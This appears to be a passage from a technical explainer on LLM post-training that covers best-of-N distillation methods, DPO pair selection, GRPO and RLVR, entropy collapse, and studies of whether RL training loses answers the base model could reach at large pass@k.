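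BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, does all its sampling before training starts. They draw eight answers per prompt and keep both the best and the worst. One part of the objective is ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer. The other part compares the pair. Under the true best-of-n distribution, the log of the ratio between the best answer's probability and the worst answer's probability rises, on average, by

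(n−1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)),

which is 18.15 for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model to increase the log-ratio by this amount, so there is no penalty strength to tune here either.

Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. Fine-tuning on the best answers alone barely improved on the original model in the BoNBoN experiments. Training only on the ratio can lower the probability of both answers, as long as the worst one falls faster, and in practice the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Versions of DPO and a related method, IPO, that matched BoNBoN's win rate nearly doubled the average response length.

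*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses the same target as BOND but minimises only the backward divergence, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The quantiles are estimated once, before training, so N is just a number in the formula, and raising it from 10 to 100 needs no extra samples. A statistical test found no difference between quantile estimates from 250 samples and estimates from 600 on any of 5,000 prompts. Training with estimates from only 32 samples, which took ten minutes to draw on one GPU, still produced a model that performed competitively.

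"Variational Best-of-N Alignment" tested its method by training GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews. It ran each method at many settings and identified the models with the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence. Variational best-of-N produced 50% of these models, DPO 42%, and BoNBoN and PPO with the standard objective 4% each. Variational best-of-N also produced half of the best models when average reward replaced win rate. Best-of-N sampling itself still did better than every trained model.

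WIND changes the sampling within each round so that two answers per prompt are enough. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that repeated best-of-N converges to an equilibrium of a game between two models, in which each model's payoff is the average logarithm of its win rate against the other. This payoff is hard to estimate because one comparison gives only a 0 or a 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Yang and colleagues replace it with the win rate itself, which a single comparison estimates without bias. They show that the game with this new payoff has nearly the same solution as the original when the KL penalty is small.

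They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. WIND reached 77.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 76.1% for their own variant of J-BOND. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, WIND scored 8.20 and the J-BOND variant 7.78. These scores are weak evidence that WIND produces a better model, because the maths gap is only about one point and MT-Bench has only 80 prompts. The saving in samples is probably more reliable.

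| Method | Samples per prompt | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| J-BOND | 3 at each step | The better of two anchor answers, and a penalty for scoring below both |
| BoNBoN | 8 before training | The best and worst answers |
| Variational best-of-N | 200 before training in the summarisation test, plus new ones during training | The log-quantile of its own answers |
| WIND | 2 in each round | Which of two answers won |

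### Two hundred samples per prompt

Despite these results, plain fine-tuning on best-of-N samples can work well with far more samples, as it did in *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024). *ALMA* started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3 8B, 5,000 example answers and 4,000 human ratings of answers. In each of ten rounds, it drew 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts and kept the best one, generating about 100 million answers in total. The whole process, including training, took roughly five days on 512 H100 GPUs.

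GPT-4o graded answers to five sets of prompts, and the average grade rose from 7.94 for the model trained only on the 5,000 examples to 8.22 for the final model. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose training used millions of human annotations, got 8.25. ALMA used a different model to choose the training answers, so the gain doesn't come only from fitting answers to GPT-4o's grading. The improvement took many rounds, with the score from a second grader, a separate reward model, rising from 7.78 to 7.89 after one round and to 8.34 after ten.

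Several details of the recipe seem to matter. Every round restarted from the pretrained model and used all the data collected so far, because the latest model might have overfitted or forgotten things. The 200 answers came from the latest model and two models trained only on the original examples. Sampling only from the latest model reinforced made-up facts.

The scores also had to be fine enough to distinguish between 200 answers. ALMA's judge is a language model that rates answers from 0 to 10, and at first many answers got the same whole number. Yasunaga and colleagues instead averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. This raised the judge's accuracy on a standard test of judges from 66.9% to 84.6%.

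The best answer was still improving at N = 200. But with the total number of samples fixed, drawing 400 answers per prompt for half as many prompts gave almost the same result as drawing 200 (7.88 against 7.89). Drawing 100 answers per prompt for twice as many prompts gave 7.80.

Plain imitation may simply need a lot of data to work well. A best-of-N sample is a winning answer, but most of its wording is text the model would have produced anyway, and nothing in it marks which parts made it win. When Yasunaga and colleagues ran the same recipe with DPO, which also trains on a losing answer, DPO was ahead after one round (7.99 against 7.89), but plain imitation was slightly ahead after five (8.20 against 8.16).

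### Choosing the rejected answer

Developers usually use the highest-scoring sample as DPO's preferred answer and the lowest-scoring sample as the rejected one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this stops working as the number of samples grows. They trained four models on pairs chosen from between 5 and 200 samples. Using more samples did not steadily improve the models and often made them worse.

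To find out why, they drew 200 answers per prompt and chose seven: the best, the worst, and those scoring closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows how often three versions of each model beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following that corrects for length. In all three, the preferred answer is the best of the 200.

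| Starting model | Rejected: the worst of 200 | Rejected: 2 standard deviations below the mean | Rejected: 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.1% | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.5% | 34.2% | 19.8% |

When the rejected answer was nearly as good as the preferred one, the model had trouble telling them apart and learned little. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers is probably bad in some obvious way, so learning to avoid it does little to improve the answers the model normally gives.

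This also explains why the usual practice works with few samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of 5 samples is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. Xiao and colleagues' final rule uses the best of all the samples as the preferred answer and the worst of only five as the rejected one. With this rule, performance kept improving as they drew more samples. Yasunaga and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. In their DPO runs, pairing the best answer with a random one worked better than pairing it with the worst.

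### How close one sample comes to best-of-N

In the clearest result, from Gui and colleagues, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with BoNBoN won about 85% of comparisons with the original model on a dialogue task. Best-of-N wins N/(N+1) of the time, so best-of-8 would win 88.9%, and 85% corresponds to an N between 5 and 6. One sample from the trained model was therefore roughly as good as the best of five or six from the original. The test was favourable, because Gui and colleagues used the same scorer to choose the training answers and to determine the wins.

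Amini and colleagues tried a harder target, best-of-100, on summaries of Reddit posts, and used a larger reward model for evaluation than for training. Variational best-of-N came closer to best-of-100 than any other trained model did, but stayed below it at every sampling temperature. In one example, the original model's summary scored 3.1, the trained model's 6.8 and the best of 100 samples 9.2. Training closed about 60% of the gap for that post, which may not be typical.

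The trained model falls short for several reasons. One is that the training data is finite. Best-of-N defines a target for every possible answer to every prompt, but training uses only a few answers per prompt, with noisy estimates of how good they are.

Another reason is the conflict between prompts that share parameters, which best-of-N avoids by choosing separately for each prompt.

The hardest problem is generalising to new prompts. Best-of-N can score several attempts at the actual question, while the trained model has to get it right without seeing any scores. Suppose a model has no way to work out the answer to some type of question and guesses among ten options. With a perfect verifier, best-of-16 succeeds 81% of the time. Training could make the model memorise the answers in the training set, but on a new question, one sample would still be right only 10% of the time. Now suppose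 a second model knows a method that reliably gives the right answer, but uses it on only one try in ten. Its success rates with one sample and with best-of-16 are the same as the first model's, so pass@k can't distinguish the two, but training could teach the second model to use its method every time, including on new questions.

Writing style and tone are probably more like the second case, since the same habits improve answers to many different prompts. This is consistent with the summarisation results of Amini and colleagues, who trained only on posts from two relationship forums. Their models did about as well on posts from other forums as on new posts from those two.

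## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Training a model only to imitate its best samples discards the failures, which are most of what it writes on hard problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from both its successes and its failures, and the updated model writes the next batch of answers.

### One GRPO update

A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One update on one prompt works as follows:

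1. The current model writes a group of G answers.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and the tokens of answers with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages produce larger changes.

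Suppose the model writes eight answers to the Codex odd-numbers problem and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer had passed, its advantage would have been 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

Subtracting the average makes the updates less noisy. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a common safeguard called clipping. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the direction set by its advantage, the current batch stops pushing it further.

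GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a program fails because of its last line, the update also makes the good lines before it less likely. Other samples that share those lines and pass can offset this, so learning which parts matter takes many samples.

### How far the ideal result moves each prompt

Recall that with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If p is the original chance of a correct answer, then before rescaling the correct answers have a total weight of p × e^(1/β), and the wrong answers still have 1 − p. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the two, so

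odds of success after training = odds before × e^(1/β),

where the odds are p/(1 − p). With β = 0.5 the multiplier is 7.4. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

| p before | p after | Gain in pass@1 | Samples needed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 2,995 → 407 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 299 → 42 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 29 → 5 |
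| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 10 → 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 5 → 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.085 | 2 → 1 |

Training raises pass@1 most on prompts where the model already succeeds about a quarter of the time. At an initial success rate of p = 0.001, training reduces the number of samples needed by over 2,500, but a user who takes only one answer will still almost never get a correct one.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) points out that a rise in p from near zero to 0.1 counts as much in the objective as a rise from 0.9 to 1, although the second is usually much easier. The KL penalty is also larger for the first. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.1 requires at least 0.37 nats of KL divergence, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 requires 0.11. At β = 0.5 the penalties are 0.18 and 0.05, and each rise adds about 0.1 to the reward, so only the second increases the objective.

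Real training can be much less even than the formula implies. Yang (2026), in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. Before training, the model solved each of two competition problems on 14 of 128 tries. After training, it solved one on 105 tries and the other on none. Chance in the sampling doesn't explain this, because each half of the 128 tries gave nearly the same result. Yang suggests that prompts with the same p can differ in their wrong answers. If most of the failures give the same wrong answer, training can reinforce that answer instead of the correct one.

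Some developers also leave out the KL penalty, as Cui and colleagues did by default. With β at zero, the ideal model would always succeed on any prompt where p was above zero. In practice, how far training gets depends on whether the samples provide anything to learn from.

### Groups in which every answer fails

If all G answers fail, their rewards all equal the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. This happens with probability (1 − p)^G, which is 92% for p = 0.01 and G = 8. A group in which every answer passes also contributes nothing, so very easy prompts waste samples too.

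With groups of eight, about 96% of groups for the Codex cipher problem would provide no signal, compared with 23% for the odd-numbers problem and 43% for the easy list problem. For the list problem, the groups without signal are those in which every answer is correct. Doubling the group size to 16 would lower the cipher figure only to 92%. A group would need 139 answers to have an even chance of including a correct one for the cipher problem.

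Cui and colleagues drop all-correct and all-wrong groups from the batch. This saves computation on the update, but the hard prompts still go untrained.

The model also improves slowly on hard prompts that do provide a signal. On average, training raises the log-odds of success in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, reduces this 25-fold difference to about fivefold, assuming groups large enough to include some successes.

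Without correct answers from outside, the model can improve on such prompts only by training on other prompts. If it learns from easier problems to check its array indices, its chance of solving the cipher problem may rise enough for a correct answer to appear in some later group.

### Why the samples become more alike

RLVR tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Researchers track this with entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens the model samples. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of every token, and 0.69 when it always chooses between two equally likely tokens.

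Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. In runs of 2,400 update steps, on average across the models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

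They found that one formula fitted all of these runs:

accuracy = c − a × exp(H),

where H is the entropy and a and c are constants fitted to each model and its training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of c − a. For example, if a = 0.3 and c = 0.8, a model with an entropy of 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.31 and can't get past 0.5. For the Qwen2.5 family of open-weight models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points on maths and 1.2 on programming. GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve on the 7-billion-parameter model, so switching between them would not have raised the ceiling.

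Whether an update lowers entropy depends on how likely the rewarded choice already was. Suppose a model picks one approach with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, giving an entropy of 0.50. If the likelier approach works and training raises it to 0.9, entropy falls to 0.33. If the rarer approach works and training raises it to 0.3, entropy rises to 0.61. In general, entropy falls when the likelier choices also have the higher advantages. A model that is already fairly good is mostly rewarded for choices it was likely to make anyway. Cui and colleagues found this link between likelihood and advantage throughout training, most strongly on easy prompts.

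Later work gives weaker support for the details of this explanation. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the same relationship during training and found only weak correlations with the step-to-step change in entropy. It suggests that the derivation assumes a simpler optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes) than the one used in practice. The explanation may still be right about the overall direction of the change in entropy.

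The formula isn't a general law either. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers saw different patterns with other models, or when training included answers from outside the model. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several algorithms and found that ranking them by entropy gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71.0% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 77.2% for the best algorithm.

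Slowing the fall in entropy can still help. KL-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues, adds a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the fall. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training software they used, gives results on seven maths tests. KL-Cov raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score from 45.8 with plain GRPO to 52.2, but the 7-billion-parameter model's only from 38.6 to 40.6. On one of the tests, AIME 2024, it raised the larger model's score from 21.8 to 36.8. With bigger increases allowed before clipping instead, the larger model scored 35.6 on that test but averaged only 47.2 over all seven.

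A related method, Clip-Cov, exempts some of these tokens from the update instead. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had begun to hit the length limit before reaching a result, so almost every sample failed. Groups in which every sample failed provided little training signal to help the model recover.

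### How much one answer improves

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was an early sign that the gains can be large. Guo, Yang and colleagues trained it by applying GRPO directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 Base, without first fine-tuning on example answers (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format.

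Pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If every problem had been equally hard, the original model would have needed nine tries per problem and a perfect verifier to match that. It would probably have needed more, because uneven difficulty lowers pass@k. The trained model also wrote longer answers, so each try used more compute.

Sampling still helped after training. A majority vote over 16 of the trained model's answers scored 86.7%, almost nine points above a single answer.

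The original model may have been unusually well prepared for reinforcement learning. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that the model's pretraining data could have included outputs from other companies' models, so some of the reasoning that reinforcement learning brought out may have come from those outputs.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward did not cover readability, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of readable examples. That version scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, and reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. After more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the final model reached 79.8%.

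Gains are smaller when the starting model already reasons well. Yang tested four RLVR models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, whose starting models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On 1,060 competition problems, pass@1 rose by 3.7 to 11.4 points.

A low limit on answer length can exaggerate such gains. Yang measured one of these models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, on a separate set of 1,000 maths problems. It was 19.1 points ahead of its starting model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but only 7.6 points ahead with 32,000. At the lower limit, the starting model hit the limit on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for the trained model. More than half of the gain at 8,000 tokens came from this difference, and a user could have got that part from the starting model by raising the limit.

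Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, finished about 99% of its answers both before and after RLVR, so cut-off answers explain little of its gain. RLVR raised its pass@1 on the same 1,000 problems by 14.8 points. Its pass@128 was 2.1 points lower, though the evidence wasn't strong enough to establish a real loss. Yue and colleagues had earlier reported crossovers, where the base model overtakes the trained one at large k.

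### Eight samples against 256

The strongest result for the proposal so far comes from *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), where a trained model did better with eight samples than its starting model did with 256. *AuxSpec* trained models to write program specifications in Lean, a proof-checking language. A specification defines which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct, so that a prover can later check a program against it. The paper's format pairs each specification with a version that Lean can run, so ordinary test cases can show whether the specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

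To count as correct, a specification must compile, pass its tests and satisfy several language-model judges. One judge checks that the specification doesn't just restate an algorithm for solving the problem. Because language models do part of the checking, the verifier is less reliable than a proof checker.

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3.8-27B and fine-tuned it on 19,492 examples, most written by larger models and the rest from three rounds of expert iteration. They then ran reinforcement learning on 13,637 tasks from 8,579 other problems, with 16 answers per group. In some tasks the model had to write a program rather than a specification, and in 40% of each batch it had to repair one of its own failed answers. None of the 300 test problems appeared in either stage.

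The fine-tuned model rarely wrote an acceptable specification. In 37% of the specification groups, all 16 answers failed, so a reward of 0 or 1 would have provided no signal. Wang and colleagues instead gave 0.1 to an answer that didn't compile, 0.2 to one that compiled but failed its tests, 0.4 to one that failed only the final quality check, and 1 to one that passed everything. With this partial credit, 88% of the all-fail groups had varying rewards and could contribute to training.

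The effect of partial credit changes as the model improves, because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. On the programming tasks, correct but slow programs got a reward of 0.5. Early on, when few groups included a fast program, 0.5 was often above the group's average, and slow programs grew from 14.5% of correct answers to 67.4%. Once fast programs became common, 0.5 was below average, and the share of slow programs fell to 0.4%.

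| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5% | 14.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 18.7% | 40.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.7% | 84.3% |

Claude Opus 5, the best of the frontier models tested, had a pass@1 of 57.7%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had only made occasional successes more frequent by drawing up to 256 samples per problem from the model before and after that stage. The reinforcement-trained model had a pass@8 of 88.2%, while the starting model reached only 85.7% with 256 samples. Of the 300 problems, both models solved 256, only the reinforcement-trained model solved 33, only the starting model solved 1, and neither solved 10.

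The starting model might have solved some of the 33 with more samples. Doubling from 128 to 256 samples still added 2.7 points, although each doubling added less than the one before. But a success chance of one in several thousand would be useless to most users.

The result probably depends heavily on the task. Every problem requires writing Lean that compiles, and the starting model was bad at this. Compilation failures fell from 49.0% of answers in the first 40 steps to 15.5% in the last 40. Learning to write Lean that compiles on some problems would raise the chance of success on the others, including problems the model had never solved. In competition maths, a model that already writes fluent solutions has fewer such shared skills left to learn.

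Checking errors seem unlikely to explain the result. Experts confirmed 90 of 100 accepted specifications. During reinforcement learning, pass@1 also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a separate 189-problem benchmark that scores specifications against human-written references. This shows that the model had not simply learned to satisfy the judges used in training.

Specialising the model reduced its general ability somewhat, mostly during fine-tuning. Qwen3.8-27B originally scored 84.1% on the 2025 AIME. Fine-tuning on the Lean examples cut this to 31.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 69.3%, even though none of the tasks were competition maths.

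## Testing whether training loses answers the original model could reach

After reinforcement learning, the AuxSpec model failed on only one of the 257 test problems that its starting model had solved. Earlier experiments in maths and programming had suggested that the base model solves more problems than the trained model when both have enough tries. If so, a user who draws hundreds of answers and checks them with a verifier could pay for the training and solve fewer problems.

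### The crossover in Yue and colleagues' tests

Yue and colleagues compared published RLVR models with their starting models. In maths, the starting models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Their RLVR versions were trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. The researchers also tested two models known for strong AIME 2024 results, two programming models and one model that reasons about images. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and most answers could run to 16,384 tokens. They drew 128 samples per problem on most maths benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest.

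The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

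Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others.

| | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
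| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On new problems, the same 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Stopping at step 150 would have kept 15 of the 18 points of pass@1 gained on new problems and avoided most of the loss in pass@256.

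The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, and subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On the new problems this gap ranged from 41 to 45 points and averaged about 43. They treat the gap as the room left for training to improve, although no training method is likely to recover successes that came from lucky guesses.

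In the same experiment, the base model didn't always overtake the trained models by k = 256. Three of the six trained models matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six beat it on MATH-500.

Some obvious remedies did not solve the problem. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Drawing 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's. This also helped a little, so the trained model's lower randomness explains only part of the gap.

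One study concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes existing reasoning more frequent without adding new reasoning. Part of its evidence was that the base model already gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. That check covered only two AIME problems, so it is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A high pass@1,024 is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless someone also checks the solutions.

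*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why base models seem to catch up. It proposes CoT-pass@k, which counts a sample as a success only if its answer and its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model writes before the answer, are both correct. The formula is otherwise the same as for pass@k. If 10 of 1,024 samples have the right answer but only 2 of those have sound reasoning, pass@100 is 0.64 and CoT-pass@100 is 0.19.

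There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge. It checked each solution several times, and they compared three rules for combining its verdicts: at least one approval, majority approval, or unanimous approval.

They tested DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the trained models in Yue and colleagues' study, against its base model. They found the same crossover with ordinary pass@k. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are the better test because they were released after the base model's training data cutoff. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and another competition set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

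Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of the samples reason soundly, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time while unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. Under GRPO, the sound samples have an average advantage of +1.46 and the unsound ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning. If a flawed shortcut gave the right answer more often than sound reasoning, training would reinforce the shortcut instead. In their training run, almost all answers to the easier training problems were correct after 180 steps, but a substantial share still relied on flawed reasoning.

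Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing, so they checked some solutions by hand for problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of tries. In school maths, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems whose answers the model could guess without reasoning. Of the seven remaining hard problems that the base model solved, five had a sound solution, one had none, and one was ambiguous because the solution skipped steps. The trained model had sound solutions to four of six.

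These checks show that base models do sometimes reach hard answers by sound reasoning. They are too small to rule out an effect from guessing, since a single AIME problem changes pass@k by 3.3 points. The automated judge may also reject correct base-model solutions that skip steps. Guessing probably explains some of the crossover on AIME, but it explains much less of the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found in programming, because a wrong program rarely passes every unit test.

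### Deciding whether two curves really cross

Suppose the trained model's curve dips below the base model's at k = 50 and stays below it up to k = 128. The dozens of estimates in that range all reuse the same samples, so bad luck on a few problems can pull them all down together. Separate error bars at each k don't solve this.

For each prompt, Yang subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's at every k, then averages these differences over prompts to get a curve. To estimate how far chance could move this curve, the method multiplies each prompt's deviation from the average by a random number, using the same number at every k, and repeats this 4,000 times. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Yang accepts a crossover only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k.

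The limit on answer length can change the result. On one set of 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B never fell behind its base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With 16,000, the curves crossed at k = 27, but the band confirmed a crossing only with 32,000. The lower limits had hidden a real loss by cutting off the base model's answers.

A low token limit can also create a loss. In programming tests with a limit of 8,000 tokens, two trained models, DeepScaleR and ProRL-1.5B, beat their base model on the first try, and Yang found no confirmed loss at larger k. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models ran out of tokens more often than the base model and scored below it at every k up to 64.

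Yang then applied the test to nine public RLVR models at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one met the criterion, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B that Yue and colleagues had also tested. Its band fell below zero only from k = 114, by less than a tenth of a point, and the result didn't hold after correcting for testing several models. Three other models from that study also visibly crossed, but none of these crossings met the criterion.

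Those unconfirmed crossovers may still be real. Yang simulated the ProRL comparison, with 1,000 problems and 256 samples from each model, assuming the trained model really did lose at large k. The test for any loss detected it only 21% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would have required about 8,000 problems.

### New problems and a 32,000-token limit

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems and removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set. Yang then drew 128 answers per problem from each model, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer.

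| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Solved only by the base model | Solved only by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 problems | 12 problems |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | 33 problems | 11 problems |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | 14 problems | 22 problems |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | 22 problems | 21 problems |

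(The last column follows from the two before it.)

The band confirmed crossovers for both 1.5-billion-parameter models and placed the first loss between about 11 and 63 samples. The few answers that still hit the limit can't have caused the loss, because almost all of them came from the base model and put it at a disadvantage. Neither 7-billion-parameter model had a confirmed loss. AceReason's estimated lead lasted to k = 128, though the band confirmed it only up to k = 33.

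This result shows that RLVR doesn't always cause a crossover within 128 samples. It doesn't show that larger models avoid one, because these two pairs of models differ in their training as well as their size. Where Yang confirmed a crossover, the loss at 128 samples was about 2 points, compared with gains of 8 to 11 points on the first try.

### Problems stuck on one wrong answer

About 3% of the 1,060 problems account for the loss in the two smaller models. The base model solved each of these 33 problems, which Yang calls locked, at least once in 128 tries, and the trained model never did. Removing them made both crossovers disappear. This had to happen at k = 128, where the deficit equals the number of lost problems minus the number of newly solved ones. A more informative test removed the 33 hardest problems the base model had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results,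 and both crossovers remained.

Some apparent losses are also due to chance, since a batch of samples can easily miss a rare success. Yang therefore drew thousands more samples for 22 problems that ProRL had lost in the 16,000-token test. Thirteen still had no success in 4,352 tries, so most of these losses were practically permanent.

On locked problems, the trained model usually finished its reasoning and gave a clear answer, but it tended to give the same wrong one. In the 32,000-token tests, the most common wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of all answers to these problems, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the trained model could still solve. In about half the cases, this answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer. On one geometry problem, ProRL's reasoning identified the overlap it needed to account for but then dismissed it. ProRL answered 89/125 in 125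 of 128 tries, while the correct answer is 179/250.

On nine locked problems, Yang started ProRL's answers with the opening of a correct solution by the base model, but this hardly helped. With the first 128 tokens supplied, none of 288 attempts succeeded. With 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution, 44 of 256 attempts succeeded, but five of the nine problems still had no successes.

The trained models improved on most other hard problems. The base model had solved 27 of the competition problems exactly once in 128 tries. DeepScaleR could no longer solve 16 of these and ProRL could no longer solve 12, but their typical success rate on the rest was seven times higher than the base model's. RLVR therefore seems to affect hard problems unevenly, making many much easier to solve and a few nearly impossible.

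Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, made a similar count for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over five maths benchmarks. After GRPO, the model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems and newly solved 5.4%. The net loss of 0.9 points is equivalent to little more than one AIME problem, because three of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each. With their own method, the model no longer solved 2.8% and newly solved 6.3%. The method aims to find parameter values where small changes do little damage. At regular intervals, it shifts the parameters in the direction that harms the training objective most, computes the update there, and applies it to the original parameters.

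Their programming results show a clearer loss. On a set of basic Python problems, GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 42.3% to 56.7% but lowered its pass@256 from 91.5% to 85.6%. Their method reached 54.5% on pass@1, about two points below GRPO, and 89.6% on pass@256, recovering about four of the six points GRPO lost.

### GRPO and fine-tuning up to 4,096 samples

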